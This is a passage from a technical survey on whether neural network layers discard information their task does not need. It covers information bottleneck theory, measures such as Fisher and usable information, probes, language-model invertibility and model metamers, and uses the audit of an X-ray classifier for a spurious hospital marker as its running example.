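| Both | 1.58 | 0.83 | −0.9 | −15.0 |

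Lower is better, so colour alone is the best of the four at β = 3, and keeping both is best at β = 20. Shape alone is never best, because it uses as many bits as colour but is less informative about the label. Therefore, even a network that solved the bottleneck problem perfectly could discard the task content and keep the spurious feature.

### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so information about the input or the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. They proposed that training moves each layer towards the best available trade-off between discarding information about the input and keeping information about the label.

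Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested this in 2017 on fully connected networks of up to seven layers, trained on a simple two-class task. They tracked both quantities for each layer throughout training. At first the layers gained information about both the input and the label. A longer compression phase followed, in which information about the input fell while information about the label stayed roughly constant. The compression was surprising because the loss had no term that rewarded it.

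Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Once the network fits the training data, the average adjustment is small compared with the random variation between batches. The weights then drift randomly among settings that fit the data about equally well, which, they argued, gradually removes irrelevant detail from the layers. They also argued that compression helps networks perform well on new data.

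Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged these claims in 2018. They found the compression phase in networks with saturating activation functions, such as tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. They usually did not find it with the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) recounts that the team also saw compression-like behaviour when they used the whole training set for every adjustment. Doing so removes the batch noise that was supposed to cause compression.

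Saturation can look like compression when researchers estimate information by sorting activations into bins, as they often do. Suppose a neuron computes tanh(wx) and the bins are 0.1 wide. With w = 1, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into different bins. With w = 5, both give more than 0.999 and share a bin. The estimated information falls as the weight grows, although the function still gives every input a different value.

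Layers may discard information even when no separate compression phase is found. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei point out that a layer can lose information about the input from the start, because of its random initial weights, without later going through a phase in which it loses more. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that compression could occur during training even with ReLU when the inputs contained task-irrelevant information, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The same paper describes later work that reports a fitting phase and a compression phase in VGG16, a much larger image network.

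Researchers still do not agree on how general this compression is. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) attributes it mainly to architecture, since layers usually get narrower towards the output. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) extends the question to language models, whose training it treats as lossy compression. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) judges many earlier analyses unreliable because their results depend heavily on how researchers estimated the information. It therefore studies networks whose activations take only two values, which keeps the mutual information finite, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better performance on new data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that networks can also perform well without clear compression, or compress and still perform poorly. Training sometimes compresses hidden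 layers, but an auditor cannot assume that it did so in a particular network.

Even a measured fall in I(X;T) would not settle the audit, because I(X;T) measures how much information about the input the network keeps without identifying which information it is. A fall of one bit could mean that the X-ray network has dropped either the hospital marker or the opacity.

The philosopher Tim Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, asks whether minimal sufficiency could at least explain what a trained network does. He starts from Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation, in which we explain why something has an attribute by dividing a population into cells. Each cell must be homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant division changes the probability of the attribute within it, and different cells must have different probabilities. Räz proves that such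 a partition is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic. Homogeneity corresponds to sufficiency, and the requirement that cells differ to minimality. For the coloured shapes, Salmon's explanation of the label would sort the images into the four combinations of shape and colour.

Räz concludes that the insight gained is limited. The partition depends only on the data distribution, so it is the same for every network that reaches the ideal output, however the network computes it. Shape and colour also have the same status in the partition, since both change the probability of the label.

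### Does training filter out ancillary information?

Akdemir (2025) argues in *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* that a network trained to reproduce likelihoods automatically filters out ancillary information. In his setting, unlike in ordinary classification, the researcher knows the family of distributions and can calculate the true likelihood during training. One intended use is a clinical trial in which hospitals share short summaries instead of patient records.

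An encoder network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages these lists over the dataset. A decoder network takes this average and a parameter value θ and estimates the log-likelihood. Write L(θ) for the true log-likelihood of the dataset and L̃(θ) for the estimate. Akdemir measures the damage by the likelihood-ratio distortion, the largest value over all pairs θ and θ′ of

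|(L(θ) − L(θ′)) − (L̃(θ) − L̃(θ′))|

He uses differences in log-likelihood because many statistical methods only compare parameter values with one another. If the distortion shrinks to zero as the sample grows, likelihood-ratio tests and maximum-likelihood estimates based on the embedding agree in the limit with those based on the full data. For the two normal draws, L(θ) is −(m − θ)² − d²/4 plus a constant. The terms without θ cancel when we subtract L(θ′), so an embedding that keeps only the mean has no distortion.

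No embedding can do this for every family unless it keeps everything, so any network that discards something is unsuitable for some task. By Akdemir's theorem, an embedding with zero distortion for all distributions must be injective, meaning that it gives different inputs different values (except on a set of probability zero). Suppose an embedding merges two equally large sets of inputs, A and B. We can choose two distributions so that points in A are a hundred times as likely under the first as under the second, and points in B are a hundred times as likely under the second as under the first. A point in A is then strong evidence for the first distribution and a point in B for the second, but that distinction is lost in the embedding. The averaging network never merges whole regions in this way, since its level sets are lines, but distributions whose densities differ along those lines lead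 to the same conclusion.

Akdemir argues that the encoder automatically learns to drop ancillary statistics because they do not help predict the likelihood. But the training loss only penalises errors in the decoder's estimate, so keeping extra information in the encoder does not increase the loss as long as the decoder ignores it. Akdemir lists redundant dimensions among what training discards, yet he also notes that an embedding with more dimensions than the family has parameters can reach almost zero error while still containing redundant dimensions.

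In the normal example, the loss that Akdemir recommends rewards the encoder for keeping ancillary information. It compares complete log-likelihoods, because criteria for choosing between models need their actual values and not just differences. The decoder must then reproduce the term −d²/4, so an embedding with zero error has to preserve the size of d, which is ancillary. Akdemir also offers a loss based on differences, in which this term cancels. That loss allows the encoder to drop d but doesn't favor doing so, since an encoder that averages x and one that averages both x and x² can both reach zero. The term also disappears from the complete log-likelihood if we measure all densities relative to N(0,1), so whether the recommended loss preserves the size of d depends on a choice of reference density that has no bearing on θ.

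Akdemir proves that an embedding is independent of every ancillary statistic if the family is a complete exponential family, the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the family has parameters, and the error is zero. The last step of the proof uses Basu's theorem. With the recommended loss and ordinary densities, no continuous embedding of the two normal draws can meet these conditions, because one number would have to encode both m and the size of d. The conditions also exclude cases like the uniform family, whose minimal summary contains the ancillary range.

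Akdemir's experiments do not test the claim, because no network had to discover the statistics. For normal samples with unknown mean and variance, replacing the sum of the draws with the pair of sums that theory identifies as sufficient reduced the error per observation from 1.74 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, as the factorization criterion predicts. For Cauchy samples, going from one sample quantile to eight reduced the error from 1.36 to 0.54, in line with the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. In simulated trials with five hospitals, each hospital used known formulas to compute and send 16 numbers that are sufficient for linear regression. The test detected a treatment effect of 0.3 in 99.8% of the trials, the same as with pooled patient data.

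Only one experiment trained a network. The data were 1,000 points in ten dimensions from a mixture of three normal distributions, and the 30 unknown parameters were the coordinates of the three means. A 16-dimensional embedding produced log-likelihoods that correlated at 0.987 with the true ones across 50 parameter settings near the truth. The embedding has fewer dimensions than there are parameters, and the mixture is not an exponential family, so the independence theorem does not apply. The distortion was 0.21 per observation, or 210 for the whole dataset. A standard test of all 30 parameters at the 5% level has a threshold of about 22 in log-likelihood difference, so an error of 210 could easily reverse its result. Akdemir also did not check whether any embedding was independent of an ancillary statistic. A direct test would train a wide embedding on pairs from N(θ,1) and see whether a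 probe could recover d.

### Layers that provably keep enough

Proofs that layers can be sufficient are easier to find than proofs that they are minimal. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* gives two proofs of sufficiency, both of which treat a neuron as a comparison between the input and an anchor point, which is the neuron's list of weights.

The first proof concerns very wide layers. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, the anchor points fill the region where inputs occur, so any two different inputs eventually differ in their comparison with some anchor. The layer becomes injective and is therefore sufficient for every label, because it keeps everything about the input, including d and the hospital marker. This remains true during training if the weight updates never collapse the set of anchors, which is hard to guarantee in general, according to the paper.

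The second proof covers layers of finite width and assumes that the input space divides into a finite number of regions, each with constant label probabilities. A layer is then sufficient if it never gives inputs from different regions the same value, though it may merge inputs within a region. If the regions are convex, there are weights that achieve this with one ReLU neuron per region. If the label probabilities vary by up to ε within a region, a suitable network increases the lowest achievable classification error by at most ε, so variation of 0.001 adds at most a tenth of a percentage point.

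The second result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or merge all the inputs it could safely merge. Two small simulations accompany the proofs. In one, a network with three hidden layers of three neurons each learned to classify points from three clusters, some of which overlapped at the centre. The clusters stayed visibly separate at every layer, which is consistent with sufficiency. Neither simulation measured how much irrelevant variation the layers kept.

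### Adding a penalty for what a network keeps

A designer can add a penalty that favours minimality if ordinary training does not guarantee it. The variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes a network's representation random and adds a term to the usual loss that measures how far the distribution of representations for each input lies from one fixed distribution. A representation that reveals a lot about its input incurs a large penalty, so the network keeps details only if they improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

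In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) penalise the number of input combinations that a network uses. Their method, DeepIn, multiplies the input by a square matrix B and feeds the result to an ordinary network. Each row of B defines one combination, a weighted sum of the inputs, and each column holds one input's weights in all those sums. Two penalties push entire rows and columns to zero, which removes combinations and inputs respectively, and a third shrinks the rest of the network.

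Tan and colleagues define the minimal dimension as the smallest number of non-zero rows that allows the best possible approximation. This differs from minimal sufficiency. If a label depends only on a point's distance from the origin in the plane, that distance, a single number, is a minimal sufficient statistic. DeepIn would need two non-zero rows, because no single weighted sum of the coordinates determines the distance. The two rows also preserve the point's direction, which is irrelevant to the label.

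Tan and colleagues prove that DeepIn finds the correct number of combinations and inputs with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the real effects are strong enough and that the penalties lie in a suitable range. In one simulation with 200 inputs and a true dimension of 5, the average estimate ranged from 4.3 to 5.3, depending on how strongly the inputs were correlated. Where the average was 4.3, DeepIn sometimes dropped a combination that mattered. It still predicted better than an ordinary network in all three versions of the simulation.

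How much it removed from real data varied widely:

| Data | Inputs | Combinations kept, on average | Ordinary network | DeepIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on blog posts | 280 | 11 | error 0.424 | error 0.363 |
| Gene activity and cognitive scores | 192 | 138 | error 0.431 | error 0.416 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 332 | accuracy 95.8% | accuracy 97.3% |

The blog result is the best evidence that a trained network can work with far fewer dimensions than its input has, and the gene result is much weaker evidence. Tan and colleagues report about 30% less error on the gene data than other methods for selecting inputs, but the reduction is about 3% when compared with an ordinary network, which is small relative to the variation between runs. DeepIn selected 64 genes in every run, but 14 of them had p-values above 0.05 in Tan and colleagues' own significance test, so the penalty may have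 kept some inputs that the task does not need.

Using only a few combinations does not separate task content from spurious features either. For the coloured shapes, the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of shape and colour. DeepIn could represent this sum with a single row of B, so the smallest possible representation of the training data would be one number that mixes shape and colour.

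## Measuring how much information a layer keeps

Training does not guarantee that a layer drops information the task does not need, so an auditor has to measure what a particular layer keeps. The obvious measure is the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and the layer's activations T, but for most networks its exact value is either infinite or the same for every layer.

### Why the exact value says so little

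If the inputs are real numbers, the averaging network's output gives the mean m to unlimited precision, and each further binary digit of m adds about one bit of information about the input. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, point out that the mutual information between a continuous input and any continuous, non-constant function of it is infinite. It is therefore infinite both for the averaging network, which discards the difference d, and for a layer that copies both inputs.

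The mutual information is finite over a finite set of inputs, but it is often constant, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* explains. If an auditor has 1,024 X-rays and a layer gives each one different activations, the mutual information is 10 bits, whatever else the layer does.

A prompt to a language model consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so it contains a finite amount of information. The model's layers usually keep all of it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, is injective for almost all weights, meaning that no two prompts produce the same hidden state. The hidden state here is the list of activations at the prompt's last token.

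A network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the idea of the proof. It gives (1,3) and (0,4) the same output only if w₁ + 3w₂ = 4w₂, so only if w₁ = w₂. The weights that satisfy this condition form a line in the plane of possible weights, and a random point has probability zero of falling exactly on a line. The proof for transformers has three steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a function of the weights. Transformers are built from very smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around each point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.
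2. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability 1. The number of prompts up to the model's maximum length is finite, so this also holds for all pairs at once.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero (apart from exceptional weights that themselves have volume zero). Any finite amount of training therefore preserves the result.

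The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions in models from six families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every possible token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3, and none collided. Models with weights rounded to four or eight bits had no collisions either, although the theorem does not cover them.

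Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the activations at every position of one layer. The activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first position's activations, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order.

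*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different search, which selects a token only after optimisation has finished. At its most thorough setting, the search recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2, and most of its errors involved common function words. SIPIT recovered 100% in the same comparison, so those errors came from the search and not from missing information.

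Read strictly, these results mean that a language model's layers discard nothing. Each level set contains a single prompt, so every layer is trivially sufficient for any label of the text. Even the output may keep everything. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token usually determine its final hidden state, up to a linear transformation. In practice, the network trained in that paper to recover prompts did so exactly for 51% of prompts similar to its training data and 13% of prompts from a different collection.

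A layer can keep information in a form that is very hard to extract. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze several language models and trained a decoder to rebuild the input from the final activations at the last token alone. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder correctly identified 35% of the tokens in 16-token inputs but only 5% in 512-token inputs. The decoder may account for part of the difficulty, but a decoder recovered 77% of the tokens in 512-token inputs from a network that Badger had trained to reproduce its own input.

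Badger reconciles the two findings by distinguishing meanings of "invertible". A transformer is invertible on practically any finite collection of texts, because each text gets its own hidden state, but not as a function on all possible vectors. Finding the inverse may also take more than a reasonable amount of computing, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on one H100, an AI processor. Injectivity means that a layer has not erased any part of a prompt, but a reader of that layer with realistic computing power may still be unable to recover the whole prompt.

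### Adding noise, and correcting for scale

Sorting activations into bins limits their precision and makes the mutual information finite, but the resulting estimates can reflect how tightly a layer clusters its inputs rather than how much information it has lost. Adding random noise also makes the mutual information finite. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) adds noise between layers and treats the noisy network as a proxy for the original.

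The result depends on how large the activations are compared with the noise. For two draws from N(θ,1) with θ fixed, the mean m has variance 1/2. If we add normal noise with standard deviation s to the averaging network's output, the mutual information with the input is

½ · log₂(1 + 1/(2s²))

This is 2.8 bits for s = 0.1 and 6.1 bits for s = 0.01. A network that outputs 10m also has 6.1 bits for s = 0.1, although it has the same level sets as the averaging network. The number of bits describes the network itself only if the noise is part of the network, as in the variational information bottleneck.

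Cvitkovic and Koliander remove this dependence on the output's scale. They define the conserved differential information of a layer f as

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J(X)]

H is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. J measures how much f locally stretches the directions it keeps. It equals √det(DDᵀ), where D is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Multiplying the output by 10 adds log₂ 10 to both terms, so C stays the same. If f folds the input over, C falls. For example, taking the absolute value of a draw from N(0,1) lowers C by exactly one bit, because this discards the sign.

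For the two draws, the averaging network has D = (½, ½) and J = 1/√2. The mean's differential entropy is 1.55 bits, so C is 1.55 + 0.5 = 2.05 bits. A network that outputs the difference d has a differential entropy of 2.55 bits and J = √2, which also gives C = 2.05 bits. The scores are equal even though the mean keeps all of the data's information about θ and the difference keeps none. Conserved differential information measures how much a layer merges its inputs, regardless of what those inputs have in common.

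C is also hard to compare between layers of different widths. Cvitkovic and Koliander prove that further processing cannot increase C when the output space stays the same, but C can increase when the space changes. If we record the two draws in units ten times as large, each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The full pair then scores −2.55 bits and the mean −1.27, so averaging appears to add information.

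Cvitkovic and Koliander used the measure to train networks that keep as little information as possible while still predicting the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method reached about the same accuracy as ordinary training with a 20-layer network (81.6% against 81.7%) and took roughly eight times as long. The accuracy was practically the same when they switched off the penalty on C, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that discarding more information improves predictions.

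### Following information about one quantity

Fisher information distinguishes the mean from the difference because it measures information about a chosen parameter. It is defined as

I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(X;θ)/∂θ)²]

and is large when a small change in θ noticeably changes the distribution of the data. No unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/I(θ). The two draws from N(θ,1) have a Fisher information of 2. So does their mean, while either draw alone has 1 and the difference has 0. These values stay finite even when a layer is a deterministic function of a continuous input.

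Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, track this quantity from layer to layer. Computing it directly would require the probability density of hundreds of activations at once, so they start from a lower bound called the linear Fisher information:

J(θ) = (∂μ/∂θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (∂μ/∂θ)

Here μ is the average of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The bound is zero if θ changes the spread of the activations but not their average. To detect such changes, Weimar and colleagues pass the activations through random nonlinear functions, which can turn a change in spread into a change in average. They add more functions until the estimate levels off.

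One test of the method used a network that estimates the horizontal position of a small figure on a slide from very dim, noisy camera images. Before training, the network lost a large share of the Fisher information wherever a step was not invertible. After training, about 80% of the information in the images reached the output, so an unbiased estimate from that output has a variance at least 1.25 times the lower limit for the full images. On simulated, normally distributed data, almost all the information reached the output.

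The missing 20% seems to come from the range of positions the network had to handle. When Weimar and colleagues trained it on only the three central positions instead of 13, the information loss at those positions disappeared. The result illustrates that Fisher information is local, so a layer may keep nearly everything needed to tell position 5 from position 5.1 but much less of what distinguishes positions near the edge. The method assumes that each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it does not yet cover networks with connections that skip layers.

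For Lauritzen's two instruments, the choice of instrument alone has no Fisher information about θ. But a layer that keeps the reading but not which instrument produced it has less Fisher information about θ than a layer that keeps both. Fisher information can therefore show when dropping an ancillary statistic does harm. An auditor could also treat a nuisance, such as the brightness of the hospital marker, as the parameter and measure how precisely each layer reveals it. This requires images at closely spaced brightness levels, because Fisher information uses a derivative, which is undefined if the marker is only present or absent.

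### Which pixels a layer tolerates changes in

Auditors of image networks often want to know which part of the picture a layer discards. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, start from one image and add independent normal noise to each pixel. They look for the largest noise that changes the layer's activations by only a small fixed amount ε, measured as the average squared change. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise at pixel i, the layer's strict information discarding is the sum over all pixels of

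log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe)

which is the entropy of the noise. A pixel that tolerates a lot of noise contributes a large term.

Ma and colleagues also define a measure called reconstruction uncertainty. They train a decoder to rebuild the image from the activations, pass the noisy images through the layer and the decoder, and measure how much each rebuilt pixel varies. The two measures can give different results because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. A layer might not respond to one pixel of the hospital marker, but a decoder can still fill it in from the rest.

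If an auditor has already declared which region counts as evidence, a further measure, called concentration, can be calculated as the average information discarded outside that region minus the average discarded inside it. For the X-ray network, a high value would mean that the layer tolerates more noise outside the lungs than inside them.

Strict information discarding assumes independent noise, which limits what it can detect. For the averaging network, the largest permitted noise has σ = √(2ε) for both inputs, so both appear partly discarded, to the same degree. Yet the network completely discards the difference between them. Noise that raised one input and lowered the other by the same amount would leave the output unchanged, however large the noise was, but independent noise never follows this pattern exactly.

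A marker made of many pixels creates the opposite problem. Suppose a layer averages 100 pixels covered by the marker. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel changes the average by about σ/10, but a marker that brightens every pixel by σ changes it by σ, about ten times as much. High discarding in the corner of a film therefore does not show that the layer has lost the marker.

### Information that someone can use

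*Computational implications of reducing data to sufficient statistics* (Montanari, 2015) gives a case in which a summary keeps all the relevant information but makes that information practically impossible to use. The example is a model from physics, which we can picture as a repeated survey. Each of p people answers 0 or 1 in every round. Person i has an unknown tendency θᵢ to answer 1 and also tends to disagree with each of k known neighbours, with a known strength β. The task is to estimate every θᵢ.

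By the factorization criterion, the share of rounds in which each person answered 1 is a sufficient statistic. With the full data, we can easily estimate θᵢ from the rounds in which all of person i's neighbours answered 0. In those rounds, the ratio of 1s to 0s from person i approaches exp(2βk + θᵢ), so we take its logarithm and subtract 2βk.

Recovering the tendencies from the shares alone can be intractable. Montanari proves that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast approximation to the constant that makes the model's probabilities add up to 1. Earlier work had shown that, when each person has at least three neighbours and β is large enough, no algorithm can approximate this constant in polynomial time for all such networks unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Drawing a fresh dataset with the same summary can also be intractable, so the usual defence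 of sufficient statistics, that one can draw such a dataset, doesn't help.

A layer that kept only the shares would still be sufficient, but it would remove the joint pattern of answers that made the estimate easy.

Processing can also make information easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text has, since unlimited computing could break the code, but a human reader can use only the decrypted text. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

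H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)]

Write H_V(Y) for the lowest loss without access to X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Predictors in V must be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. It is zero whenever X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not contradict the rule that processing cannot create information, because it only makes existing information easier to use.

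Xu and colleagues also bound the error from estimating usable information with a finite sample. For many common sets of predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Estimating usable information to the same precision takes more data with richer sets of predictors.

### Probes as estimates in bits

A probe is a practical way to estimate usable information. Suppose half of the films carry the hospital marker. Without the layer, the auditor can do no better than give each film a 50% chance of carrying it, which has a log loss of 1 bit. The auditor measures the trained probe's log loss on new films and subtracts it from 1 bit to get the estimate. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a loss of 0.47 bits, so it extracts 0.53 bits. If it is equally accurate but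 always states 99% confidence, it extracts only 0.32 bits.

Accuracy alone can be even more misleading when the marker is rare. If one film in ten has the marker, a probe that always predicts "no marker" is right 90% of the time without extracting any information from the layer.

Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound, because a better-trained probe or a larger set of predictors might extract more information. The choice of predictors can also change which layer appears to keep more information about the marker. The table compares three layers. Layer A outputs a binary number that matches the marker 90% of the time. Layer B outputs two binary numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which differ exactly when the marker is present. Layer C outputs a, b and their product ab.

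| Layer | Mutual information with the marker | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe, which can only use a weighted sum of the activations, can't predict the marker from layer B because neither a nor b predicts it alone. In layer C, the sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise. If C follows B in a network, the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit even though the mutual information stays the same.

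A linear probe suits the last hidden layer because many networks compute their output scores as weighted sums of that layer's activations. At earlier layers, the rest of the network may be able to extract more information than a linear probe can.

Probes can also find information about a feature in a layer that has dropped it, if the layer keeps a correlated feature. In the training data for the coloured shapes, shape and colour match in 86% of images because both are associated with the label. A probe given only the shape can therefore extract 0.42 bits about the colour. To correct for this, the auditor can use conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond a second variable, in this case the label. The auditor gives the label to both the baseline and the probe, then measures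 how much access to the layer lowers the probe's loss below the baseline's. The layer that keeps only shape then scores 0 bits for colour, and a layer that keeps both features scores 0.29 bits.

### Colour that remains when the task does not need it

Experiments with coloured clothing images show that a layer can make a feature easy to decode even when it is irrelevant to the task. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* describes convolutional networks trained to classify FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, each coloured with one of ten colours. The researchers varied how strongly colour correlated with the type of clothing and trained five networks at each level of correlation. A linear probe could still recover the colour from the activations when the colours were random.

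With random colours, correlation with the label cannot explain the probe's success, so the layer must have kept colour itself. Colour is also ancillary here, but the training loss did not reward removing it from the hidden layer. This finding is stronger than injectivity, because the probe recovered the colour using only weighted sums of the activations.

Later layers can discard a feature that a probe decodes, so a decodable feature does not necessarily affect the output. The paper argues that a feature must be decodable to affect the output. It supports this with a lemma that a ReLU network can treat two groups of inputs as distinct features only if they are linearly separable at some layer. The proof assumes that some neuron is active for one group and never for the other, which need not be true of every network that distinguishes them.

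One proposal is to replace activations with centroids, which are sums of the derivatives of a later layer's outputs with respect to the layer's inputs. Centroids describe how the network responds near an input, not just where the layer places it. Probes trained on centroids recovered colour only to the extent that it correlated with clothing type.

This pattern would be expected if centroids reveal which features the network uses. It could also arise because, when colour and clothing type are strongly correlated, a probe can guess the colour from anything that differs between types of clothing. Centroids could therefore reveal colour even in a network that responds only to shape. Comparing images of the same clothing type would help to separate the two explanations, except at perfect correlation, where each type has only one colour.

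### Which statements each measure supports

An auditor who reports that a layer "ignores" the hospital marker should replace the word with a statement that the measurement supports:

| Measurement | Statement it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No two inputs share activations | The layer merges none of the inputs covered by the test or proof. | Whether anyone could extract the marker |
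| Low mutual information after adding noise | Someone who sees the layer through this much noise learns little about the input. | Whether less noise would reveal the marker |
| A fall in conserved differential information, at equal width | The later function merges inputs that the earlier one kept apart. | Whether those inputs differ in the marker or in the disease |
| A fall in Fisher information about the marker's brightness | Near this brightness, the later layer allows less precise estimates of it. | What happens at other brightness levels |
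| High noise tolerance in the corner of a film | Near this film, independent noise in those pixels barely changes the layer. | Whether the layer responds to the whole marker |
| A probe extracts 0.5 bits about the marker among patients with the same diagnosis | The layer contains information about the marker beyond the diagnosis, and this kind of probe can use it. | Whether the network's output depends on it |
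| A probe extracts 0 bits | This kind of probe, trained on this much data, could not find the marker. | Whether another probe could |

Showing that nobody can recover the marker requires a proof of independence. Basu's theorem provides one for the averaging network and the difference between its inputs, but only because we know the family of distributions and the function the network computes. For a network trained on X-rays, no one knows the distribution of the films well enough to prove this, so a report of failed probes should state which probes the auditor tried and with how much data.

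## Finding different inputs that the network treats as the same

Information measures estimate how much a layer keeps. An auditor can find examples of what it discards by searching for different inputs in the same level set, which is the set of inputs that the layer maps to the same value. If a chest X-ray and a very different image produce the same activations at some layer, the later layers can't distinguish them.

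### How to build a model metamer

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. *MAME* applies the word to any system, human or artificial, that processes different inputs as equivalent. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a reference input at a chosen stage of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, build one as follows:

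1. Choose a natural image and a stage of the network, and record the activations A.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the new image's pixels by gradient descent. The loss is ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the new image's activations and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. It is 0 for a perfect match.
4. After 24,000 steps, check the match, and discard the image if it fails.
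5. Ask people, or other networks, to say what the image shows.

The check in step 4 requires the activations to match better than chance on three measures of similarity, and the network to give the new image the same label as the reference. To test the match against chance, Feather and colleagues compare the three measures with their values for a million random pairs of training images. The match is never exact, so even a layer that gives every input different activations can have metamers in this sense.

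A match at one stage carries over to all later ones, but earlier stages can still differ.

For the averaging network, suppose the reference is (1,3), with mean 2, and the random starting point is (5,−2), with mean 1.5. Both numbers in an input affect the mean equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at (5.5,−1.5). The mean now matches the reference's, but the difference between the two numbers is still 7. Gradient descent leaves whatever the network does not respond to as it was in the random starting point, which is one reason metamers can look like noise.

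### Whether people recognise the results

Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten networks trained to recognise objects. They used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. In each experiment, about 20 people took part. On each trial, they saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 category icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers asked for the category rather than whether two images looked the same, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to the task.

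Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people easily recognised most of them. Recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, although the networks still labelled the metamers correctly. Results were similar for two speech networks, tested with listeners who chose among 793 words, and for image networks trained without labels.

Poor optimisation did not explain the result, since the activations generally matched well and the quality of the match did not predict recognition. A preference for texture over shape did not explain it either, because networks trained on images with altered textures had equally unrecognisable metamers. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes, made metamers easier to recognise. Random alterations of the same size did not help. Even with adversarial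 training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images.

Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Across 219 stages of various networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have invariances of their own, beyond those that the task requires.

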